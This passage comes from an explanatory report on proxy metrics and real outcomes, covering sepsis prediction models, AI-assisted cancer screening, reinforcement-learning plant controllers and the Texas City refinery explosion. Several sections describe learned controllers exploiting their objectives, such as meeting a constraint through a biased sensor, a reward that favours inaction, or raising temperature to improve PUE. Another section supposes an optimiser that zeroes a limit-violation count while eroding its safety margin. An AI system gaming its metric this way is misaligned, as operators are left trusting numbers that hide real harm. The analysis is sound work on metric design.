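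Early prediction is also harder for any model, because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model's drop was more than half as large as Epic's, so dependence on doctors' orders probably explains only part of the loss.

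### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own records. Its label is Sepsis-3, a research definition that requires a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score around the time of a suspected infection. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

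The new model is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors acted. But at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

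Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the model silently on 198,494 visits, so that its scores could not influence anyone. They compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
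| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

More than twice as many patients met one definition of sepsis as met another in the same group. Under Sepsis-3, discarding predictions made after an order for cultures or antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC, but discarding those made after the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. The lactate result matters because lactate was the most common first sign of treatment in Kamran and colleagues' data. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop for lactate, so the new model's dependence on doctors' suspicions remains uncertain.

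The result also depends on whether the model is evaluated per stay or per prediction. Most evaluations use the highest score in each stay, but a nurse sees alerts one at a time. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the version of the model without local training, and the drop was smaller in studies of locally trained versions.

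Sepsis-3 still depends on doctors' decisions, because researchers identify a suspected infection by an order for cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats, the alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can also appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition requires. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though sepsis rates at their hospitals did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

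None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after one hospital system introduced alerts. But that study identified sepsis patients from billing codes. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among patients coded as having sepsis would fall even if no additional patient survived.

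### Detection rates and later cancers

In cancer screening, the convenient measure of success is how much a test finds. For colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, that measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Adenomas are benign growths, a few of which eventually become cancer, and doctors remove them during the examination. In 2014 Douglas Corley and colleagues reported that patients of doctors with higher detection rates were less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

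Computer-aided detection marks possible growths on the doctor's screen and raises the detection rate. Patient Care Online reports that the increase comes largely from tiny growths unlikely to become dangerous. Detection of advanced growths also rose, but only by about 2 percentage points (relative risk 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.32). Corley's result came from comparing doctors, and a doctor who finds many adenomas may also be more thorough in finding and removing dangerous ones. Software that mainly adds tiny growths to the count may not bring the same benefit.

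Three expert panels reached three different conclusions in 2025:

- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. In AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the panel calls the detection rate an important surrogate but rates the evidence on cancer and deaths as very uncertain.
- A panel for the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against the software, according to The Hospitalist (2025).
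- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommended it. ESGE expects a small reduction in cancer and deaths, but also more overdiagnosis (finding growths that would never have caused harm) and more follow-up colonoscopies.

The American and *BMJ* panels reviewed the evidence together, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a small, uncertain benefit justifies the extra procedures. Benjamin Lebwohl, who co-wrote the American guideline, told reporters that the panel was confident that AI leads to more colonoscopies and more polyps being removed, but less sure that it reduces cancer (Becker's ASC Review, *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*).

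Breast screening has better evidence. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists depending on its risk score, and marked suspicious areas for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the trial's earlier results, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced reading work by 44%.

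The trial's main measure was interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, define these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A programme cannot improve this number by detecting more harmless tumours. HealthDay (2026) reports the final rates:

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
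| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that its interval cancer rate was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The rate was 12% lower, which some reports, including ecancer's, describe as a reduction, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 19% higher. Femtech Insider, relaying the manufacturer's account, adds that aggressive cancers were 27% less common, but chance could also explain that difference, which is based on 43 cases against 59.

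epocrates reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% in the standard group. The counts imply about 80.5%. But sensitivity is calculated from both rows of counts, so it would rise even if every additional tumour were harmless. The specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

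AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the additional tumours would probably not have caused symptoms in that time. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that doctors caught years early, which could save lives, and others may never have caused harm. MASAI has not shown an effect on deaths, but it gives good evidence that a programme can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. No trial has yet given such evidence about the corresponding long-term risk in colonoscopy. If most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found later, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the standard group in later screening rounds, provided radiologists read both groups' mammograms the same way.

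## What do AI controllers gain and miss when they optimise a plant KPI?

Learned policies have been used to treat very few patients, but they already run cooling plants, a distillation column and part of a gas plant. Energy use is easier to learn from than survival because a meter records it every few minutes, so a month of operation supplies thousands of examples. Most published gains are energy savings, and their value depends on what the energy figure leaves out.

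### Deployments with published numbers

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to test a controller from DeepMind and Google at two sites. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2023) reports on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber.

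| Site | Objective | Constraints | Length | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University campus; mixed-use building | Low energy use by the chiller plant | 59 on settings, 24 on sensor readings | 3 months each | Rule-based controller, tuned beforehand | 9%; 13% |
| Data centre | Low fan power, little chilled water | Air temperatures | Over 2,000 hours in 2024 | PID controllers | 14–21% of air-cooling energy per unit of server energy |
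| Distillation column | Steady liquid level, maximum use of waste heat | Product quality, rule-based limits | 35 days, then about a year | Manual control | 40% of the steam used to hold the level |

The trial by Luo and colleagues has the best design. Every five minutes, their controller chooses settings for the chillers, pumps and cooling towers:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the fixed limits.
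2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings such as water temperature.
3. The controller discards combinations that the networks expect to break a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagree.
4. It picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tries a promising but less certain one instead, to collect data.
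5. If no combination survives, the old rule-based controller takes over.

The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and demand. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with a similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near capacity and the controller has few choices. The tests ran between seasons, so the saving over a full year may differ. Savings could be larger in an average building, where the rules are probably worse than the ones Trane had tuned for the trial.

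Zhan and colleagues used a weaker design, comparing periods they had selected for similar server loads. Their percentages also need converting to shares of the room's electricity. On one day of PID control in the second room, the servers used 617 kW and the air-cooling units 37 kW. In the autumn, with every unit under learned control, the servers used 620 kW and the units 30 kW. This cut the ratio of cooling to server energy by 20% but saved only about 1% of the room's electricity, because the chillers that supply the cold water are outside the room and not counted in the ratio.

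The learned policy slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly further. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at 80% speed uses about half its full-speed power. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that opening the valves further can slightly increase energy use in the water system, and they penalised the controller for it during training, but the reported ratio does not include that energy. The omission probably has little effect here because the chillers had to remove almost the same amount of heat either way.

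Operators at ENEOS used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report that Yokogawa sponsored. Engineers trained a reinforcement learning controller on a simulator, and operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. In early 2022 the controller ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. It has been in routine use for more than four years.

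Only the companies have reported the ENEOS figures. A footnote in Yokogawa's announcement limits the 40% saving to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, for example, the column's total steam use would fall by 10%. The baseline is manual control, so the figure doesn't show how much a better conventional controller would have saved, although Yokogawa maintains that conventional methods could not do the job. Four years of use is good evidence that the controller is dependable, but much weaker evidence of how much steam it saves.

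Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several learned controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control acid gas removal. Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reports that the plant initially used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. These are also the companies' own figures. Amine is the liquid that absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the gas, so using less of it is a gain only if the treated gas stays clean enough to sell.

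The best-known figure in this field dates from 2016, when Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, and describes the two sites with Trane as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. There is therefore some evidence from working plants, but it is limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that deployment evidence has lagged behind the algorithms.

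### Accurate predictions that ignore the controls

Controllers like the one at the Trane sites rely on a model, which is usually judged by its prediction error. Luo and colleagues found this measure misleading because a network with low error could still be useless for choosing settings. The old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone.

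The team therefore used engineering knowledge to write a few dozen tests, such as that running two chillers when the load is low should use more energy than running one. They chose among models mainly by how well the predictions matched these expected relationships, even when the ordinary prediction error rose. They also trained only on data from the new controller's operation because it had tried a much wider range of settings, although the old controller had left about ten times as much data.

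Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) point out in *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* that better predictions need not produce better control. Still, energy researchers often evaluate only the prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* criticises studies for reporting how accurately a model forecasts demand without measuring the resulting energy saving.

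### What the reward leaves to the constraints

In the work with Trane, the reward was minus the energy used. A chiller plant uses the least energy when it is off, so the 83 constraints had to cover almost everything the occupants care about. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some of the constraints they wrote conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. Others ruled out sensible settings that the old controller used routinely. Luo et al. and Trane relaxed these constraints during the project.

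Whether a constraint is met also depends on the sensor used to check it. At one site the shared supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the chillers' sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared pipe. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the sensor on the shared pipe is right. If the chillers' sensors are right instead, the water is 2 °F too warm even though the constraint appears to be met.

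Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the reward omits the goal. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant for comparing controllers. The task is to bring an output from, say, 50 to a setpoint of 70 and hold it there, while limiting energy consumption and mechanical fatigue. One of the controller's three inputs drives the output, another sets how strongly the plant responds, and the third adjusts an internal calibration.

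The benchmark's standard reward is minus the sum of consumption and fatigue. According to Gu and colleagues it encourages inaction, because effort costs points and reaching the setpoint earns none. A reward based only on the setpoint error fails in the opposite way. Effort is then free, so the controller swings its inputs from one extreme to the other and the output oscillates. The researchers combined the two:

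$$R=-\left[\left(\frac{\text{setpoint}-\text{output}}{10}\right)^2+0.005\,C+0.005\,W\right],$$

where $C$ is consumption and $W$ is fatigue.

The researchers intended the last two terms as tie-breakers between policies that reach the setpoint. Close to the setpoint, however, these terms have a larger effect. An output 5 units off target is penalised 0.25 points per step, the same as 50 units of consumption, and the researchers put typical consumption at around 400. A controller could therefore score higher by settling more than 5 units off target if doing so cut consumption by a quarter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the product and cannot be determined from the simulation.

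Gu and colleagues trained three learning algorithms 50 times each. The best, TD3, either solved the task or failed badly depending on its random starting point, and one failed run drove the output to 100. The successful runs set the second input to its minimum and the third to its maximum. Gu and colleagues then fixed those two values and controlled the first input with a PID controller without its derivative term. This hybrid scored −203.46 over a 200-step test, against −204.92 for the best learned policy and −291.56 for a PID controller with the other two inputs at neutral.

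The hybrid makes sensible use of an unreliable network, which nobody has to trust once the plant is running. The 30% improvement over plain PID control is less impressive than it looks, because both discovered values lie at the ends of their ranges and an engineer would have found them by trying the four extreme combinations. The researchers also measured the improvement with the same weighted reward they used for training and tuning, so any flaws in the weights affect the result too.

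### A ratio that improves as energy use rises

Data centre operators commonly judge efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1, which would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses consumed no energy. A centre that uses 10 MW for computing and 2 MW for everything else has a PUE of 1.20.

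Suppose that a controller raises the air temperature, which cuts cooling power by 0.4 MW. The fans inside the servers respond to the warmer air by speeding up and use another 0.5 MW. These fans draw their power through the servers, so their consumption counts as computing:

| | Computing (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 1.20 |
| Warmer air | 10.5 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 1.15 |
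| More efficient servers | 9.0 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 1.21 |

The warmer air improves the PUE but increases the electricity bill. In the last row, the operator buys servers that do the same work using 1 MW less. The overhead also falls by 0.1 MW, so the centre saves 1.1 MW, but its PUE gets worse.

The controller can influence the denominator of PUE. Even if the warmer air saved no cooling power, the extra 0.5 MW of fan power would lower the PUE to 1.19. If the fans used 0.5 MW to begin with, they would need to run only 26% faster to add that much, because fan power rises with the cube of speed.

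A data centre that keeps its rooms very cold can usually save energy by warming them somewhat, and over that range PUE and total power fall together. Once the server fans speed up enough to cancel the saving, total power stops falling but PUE continues to fall, so a controller rewarded for PUE is still rewarded for raising the temperature.

Zhan and colleagues' ratio of cooling energy to server energy has the same weakness. It probably did not matter in their trial, because the learned policy slightly cooled the air in front of the servers, and cooler air does not make the server fans speed up. Minimising total power for a given amount of computing work would avoid the problem altogether. Removing the server fans from the denominator is simpler. If they use 0.5 MW at the start, the corrected ratio rises from 1.26 to 1.27 when the air gets warmer, which is at least the right direction.

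### Wastewater: less air, more nitrous oxide?

Sewage works blow air into tanks so that bacteria can convert ammonium, which is toxic to fish, into nitrate. The blowers often account for about half of the plant's electricity use. Controllers commonly regulate the concentration of dissolved oxygen, often with a setpoint near 2 milligrams per litre. Oxygen dissolves faster the further the water is from saturation, so a lower setpoint saves air. If saturation is 9 milligrams per litre, lowering the setpoint from 2 to 1 increases the gap from 7 to 8, so supplying the same amount of oxygen takes about an eighth less air.

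One danger is that the bacteria slow down and ammonium passes into the river. Plants can guard against this by using ammonium readings to correct the oxygen setpoint, in a cascade like the one on a distillation column. A learning controller could also minimise blower energy subject to an ammonium limit, and would then lower the oxygen as far as that limit allowed.

Neither arrangement measures nitrous oxide, which escapes from the tanks and, over a century, warms the climate about 273 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Bacteria that convert ammonium tend to release more nitrous oxide when oxygen is scarce. In laboratory tests on sludge, Tallec and colleagues (2006) found that emissions peaked at about 1 milligram of oxygen per litre. Too much air can also increase emissions, because oxygen carried into the unaerated tanks interrupts the conversion of nitrate into harmless nitrogen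 gas.

Suppose that a plant receives 1,000 kg of nitrogen a day and its blowers use 4,000 kWh. Lowering the oxygen setpoint saves an eighth of that, or 500 kWh, which avoids 150 kg of carbon dioxide if the grid emits 0.3 kg per kWh. If the share of nitrogen that escapes as nitrous oxide rises by just 0.1 percentage points, the plant emits another

$$1\ \text{kg}\times\frac{44}{28}\times 273\approx 429\ \text{kg}$$

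of carbon dioxide equivalent, where 44/28 converts the mass of nitrogen into the mass of nitrous oxide. The energy KPI improves, the ammonium stays within its limit, and the effect on the climate is nearly three times as large as the saving, in the wrong direction.

A rise of 0.1 points is small compared with the differences between real plants. A 2009 review by Kampschreur and colleagues found that full-scale plants released between 0 and 14.6% of their incoming nitrogen as nitrous oxide. Daelman and colleagues (2013) measured emissions from a covered Dutch plant for 16 months and found that nitrous oxide made up three-quarters of its carbon footprint. At two other plants, more than 80% of the footprint came from energy use. Energy use is therefore a fair proxy for climate impact at some plants and a poor one at others, and operators have to measure nitrous oxide to know which applies to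 theirs. Measuring for a short period may not be enough, because emissions at the Dutch plant varied with the seasons for reasons the researchers could not identify.

### Wear and other slow costs

The networks of Luo and colleagues predict 15 minutes ahead, while wear takes months or years, so the researchers kept the slowest decisions away from the learned model. Fixed rules chose the number of running chillers, and no chiller could switch on or off more than once in two hours. The team left the chillers' starting order out of the experiment because it can change only every few weeks, as use must be shared among the chillers.

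Alternating the two controllers by day was the trial's best feature for measuring energy use, but it makes wear harder to detect. If the learned controller wore out a compressor on its days, the damage would also reduce efficiency on the old controller's days, and the comparison would show almost no difference. The same is true of deposits in the heat exchangers. Detecting such damage requires separate machines for each controller or years of maintenance records. ENEOS has now run its controller for years, and its manager reports no problems related to the model, but that report doesn't cover repair costs.

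Engineers can often put a price on wear and add it to the controller's objective. Suppose an overhaul costs $60,000 and a chiller needs one every 20,000 starts. Each start then costs $3 in wear, so a controller with this charge in its objective will not start a chiller to save $2 of electricity. Because the charge applies at the moment of the start, even a controller that plans only 15 minutes ahead takes it into account. Even a fairly rough price can be much better than a price of zero.

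Putting a price on the wear may also show that it is small compared with the electricity savings. If a learned controller shortened the life of a 500,000-dollar chiller from 20 years to 17, the extra cost would be about 4,400 dollars a year, ignoring interest. Saving 100 dollars a day in electricity would be worth 36,500 dollars a year.

Penalty weights are hard to set when nobody knows what repairs will cost. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* that designers usually choose these weights by rule of thumb, and that the weights affect which policy comes out best. Gu and colleagues, for example, chose a weight of 0.005 for fatigue to keep the penalty small and did not derive it from the cost of a repair. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested an alternative in simulation, in which the designer sets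 an explicit limit and the computer adjusts a safety margin until violations are rare. This works well for a temperature or a pressure, but wear has no natural limit, so someone still has to decide how much is acceptable.

Other costs have a price, but the operator does not pay it. A sewage works pays for its electricity, but in most places it pays nothing for the nitrous oxide it emits. A controller that minimises the operator's costs will therefore not account for the gas unless a regulator or the management adds a charge for it. The risk of a major accident is even harder to price because such accidents are so rare.

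## Why can plant indicators look good just before a major accident?

Major accidents are too rare for managers to use as a regular measure of safety, so they track more frequent events. For decades, most refineries tracked injuries. The usual indicator is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In July 2004, BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, reported its "best ever" rate. On 23 March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

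### Two kinds of safety

The injury rate measures occupational safety, which covers slips, cuts, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. A fall usually hurts one person, but a leak that ignites can kill people who were not near the leaking pipe.

Gloves, machine guards and training prevent most everyday injuries, but preventing explosions requires sound pipes, working alarms and correctly sized relief valves. A campaign that gets everyone to hold the handrail will lower the injury rate without repairing corroded pipes, an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law.

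After the explosion, BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel believed that both kinds of accident usually stem from weak management systems, so some correlation between them would not be surprising (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). But explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the injury rate in a normal year. BP's rate also counted a death the same as any other injury. At a site with 1,800 employees, a death and a cut needing stitches would each add about 0.06 to the rate.

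Injury figures also do little to distinguish good plants from bad ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *US refiners, petchem producers improve safety performance in 2004* reports that 138 of the 246 refineries and petrochemical plants in a trade association's survey had no lost-workday incidents that year. The same association gave Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007, according to Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*. In April 2010 a heat exchanger there ruptured, and the fire killed seven workers. Many award winners never had such an accident, so the award was uninformative about that risk rather than a bad sign.

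### A tower that overfilled while its level appeared to fall

The fullest account of Texas City is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation column after a month of maintenance. Because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the outlet valve at the bottom stayed closed, and they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours. The level transmitter covered only part of the bottom 2.7 metres:

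| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy. Liquid lifts a weight that hangs in a chamber beside the tower, and the instrument converts the lift into a level. The lift depends on how much of the weight is under the liquid and on how dense the liquid is:

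$$\text{reading}=100\%\times\frac{h}{H}\times\frac{\rho}{\rho_0},$$

where $h$ is the submerged length of the weight, $H$ its full length, $\rho$ the density of the liquid and $\rho_0$ the density for which the instrument is set. Once the liquid covers the weight, $h/H$ stays at 1 however high the tower fills, and only the density can change the reading.

Tests after the accident put $\rho_0$ at 0.705 times the density of water. The cold liquid had a relative density of about 0.67, which gives a reading of 95% for a covered weight. At 300 °F (149 °C), the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the relative density was about 0.55, which gives 78%, the reading at 13:04. With the weight covered, the level transmitter was in effect measuring temperature, and its reading fell because the furnace was heating the liquid. The data sheet for calibrating the transmitter dated from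 1975, when the tower held a different liquid.

The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded at about 2.4 metres but was broken, and its silence seemed to confirm the reading. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years.

The flows into and out of the tower appeared on different screens, and the control system did not calculate the difference between them, although the operator could have. At 10:10 the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving, and the second figure was false. At those rates the tower would have gained about 2,000 barrels in three hours, more than half its volume.

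Shortly before 13:00 the operators finally began to drain the tower. The hot liquid leaving it passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, so the contents expanded and the level kept rising even as the amount of liquid fell. At 13:14 the liquid spilled over the top. Relief valves sent about 196,000 litres towards a drum whose stack opened into the air, and fuel shot out of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The 15 people killed were all contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest 37 metres from the drum.

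Nine months later, on 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. Its gauge stuck at around 3 a.m. while a pipeline was still filling the tank with petrol. British investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since August. An independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at 6:01 a.m. The blast injured 43 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

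### Which numbers looked good

Six days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety in 2005 "may be the best ever" and that the refinery had just made a record profit of over $1 billion. A vice-president told investigators that BP executives had considered stepping in but held back because injury rates had improved.

Other numbers at the refinery were very bad. Three accidents in 2004 had killed three people and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Losses of containment (leaks and other escapes of material) rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. A count of that size would vary by chance by only about 25 a year. Better reporting could have contributed to the increase, but the refinery's own 2005 safety plan noted that staff were failing to report incidents because they feared the consequences. The plan also warned that the refinery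 would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three BP engineers had also warned in a 2004 paper that the rate of injuries causing days away from work was a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

A cost KPI made matters worse at Texas City. A benchmarking firm found that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and in 2004 its managers set a goal of closing the 25% gap. This resembles Skogestad's advice to hold a KPI at the value of successful competitors. But Texas City ranked 79th of 82 refineries in the country for mechanical availability, the share of time its equipment was fit to run, and a plant in that condition needs more maintenance than its competitors do.

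The federal workplace safety agency also relied on injury rates. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised it for concentrating its inspections on sites with many injuries and giving too little attention to sites where a catastrophe was possible.

### What ten clean years are worth

Even a plant with no leaks, fires or deaths on its record has learned little about its risk of a major accident. If such accidents happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of none in $T$ years is

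$$P(\text{none})=e^{-\lambda T}.$$

| True rate | No accident in 10 years | No accident in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 years | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| 1 in 100 years | 90.5% | 74.1% |
| 1 in 10 years | 36.8% | 5.0% |

Suppose an owner thinks a plant's yearly chance of a major accident is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. After ten years without one, the probability that the lower rate is correct rises only from 50% to 52%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence would take 300 years without a major accident, which is longer than any plant lasts.

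Pooling data from similar plants helps somewhat. A hundred plants would have about one major accident in ten years at the lower rate and about ten at the higher, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart. But the pooled rate is an average, and the owner of a badly maintained plant could be falsely reassured by it. A clean record may also raise the risk. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that years without an accident make people complacent, as they forget what the safeguards were for.

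### Leading and lagging indicators

Engineers therefore look for events that are more common than explosions and more closely related to the causes of explosions than slips and falls are. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as leaks. A leading indicator tracks whether precautions are in place, for example the share of inspections done on time. Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the outcome in question, since a leak is a late sign of bad pipework but an early sign of a possible explosion.

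Texas City prompted an industry standard for such measures, API RP 754, which the American Petroleum Institute published in 2010 and last revised in 2021. It has four tiers:

| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, or of large quantities | The $30 million fire in 2004 |
| 2 | Smaller releases above a set threshold | The larger of the everyday leaks |
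| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems, such as exceeding a safe operating limit | Startups that filled the tower above the transmitter's range |
| 4 | Whether staff carry out safety work | 79% of process safety actions closed in 2004, against a target of 90% |

Tier 3 would have given a clear signal. In the five years before the explosion, the level rose above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half, but nobody reported these events.

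It is less clear how well the lower tiers predict the higher ones in general. Investigators nearly always find overdue repairs after an explosion, but they would also find them at many refineries that never explode. BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as any other BP refinery except Texas City. A fire there killed two workers in 2022, but that was too long afterward to show that the 2005 count predicted it.

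In a 2011 study of Norwegian offshore platforms, Trond Kongsvik and colleagues found that platforms where staff rated safety lower tended to have more oil and gas leaks afterwards. Explosions are too few for a similar test. A 2016 literature review by Paul Swuste and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a dependable indicator of process safety. Outsiders also need companies' cooperation to test whether the standard's Tiers 3 and 4 predict Tier 1. The first two tiers are suitable for public reporting, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* notes that the other two are for internal use.

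### When indicators earn bonuses

The closure rate in the Tier 4 example was 95% in 2002, and the refinery's process safety manager observed that it fell after BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003. The bonus may have encouraged real repairs, but it may also have encouraged staff to record repairs they hadn't made. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found many safety steps at Texas City that staff had marked as complete but never done.

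For example, maintenance records showed several completed work orders for the tower's broken high-level alarm, one with no labour or materials charged, but workers told investigators that they had never finished the repair. A KPI based on completed work orders would have counted each one as a success.

The alarm on the drum that overflowed is more troubling, because it passed its tests without anyone needing to cheat. Technicians tested it every six months by pushing its float up with a rod. The float had a hole in it and had filled with liquid, so it could not rise by itself, but the alarm passed because the technicians lifted the float. The plant could therefore have had a perfect score for testing alarms on schedule even though this alarm could not detect a rising level.

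These indicators are still useful. For judging major accident risk, counting overdue inspections is far better than counting minor injuries, and some managers will only fix problems if they are paid to. Bonuses tied to an indicator are safer when someone checks a sample of the reported work.

### An optimiser with a clean record

Automatic control might have prevented the overflow. The startup procedure called for a controller to hold the level reading at 50% by adjusting the outlet valve. The reading never fell below 78% in the hours before the overflow, so the controller would probably have kept draining the tower despite the faulty transmitter.

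That protection depended on a setpoint low enough to leave room for a transmitter error that nobody knew about. Operators liked to keep the level high, because losing the flow from the bottom of the tower would shut down the furnace. Suppose an optimiser raises the setpoint to 85% for the same reason. In liquid at 149 °C, the transmitter cannot read above 78% even when the tower is full. The reading would stay below the setpoint, so the controller would keep the outlet closed until the tower overflowed.

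The owner would be unlikely to learn this from results. An optimiser might save $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, by running a plant closer to its limits, but raise the rate of major accidents from 1 in 1,000 years to 1 in 100. If an accident costs $1.5 billion, roughly the financial loss at Texas City, the added risk costs an average of $13.5 million a year, before counting any deaths. Yet nine out of ten such plants would go ten years with a better KPI and no accident, so a model trained on their records would assign no cost to running near the limits.

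Tier 3 events could reveal the change much sooner. If a plant normally exceeds a safe operating limit twice a month and the optimiser raises that to six times, the difference will be clear within a few months. Engineers might then add a penalty for each event to the reward. The optimiser could respond by holding the plant just inside the limit all day, which would reduce the count to zero but leave even less safety margin if an instrument is faulty.

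## How can a gap between proxy and outcome be detected in operation?

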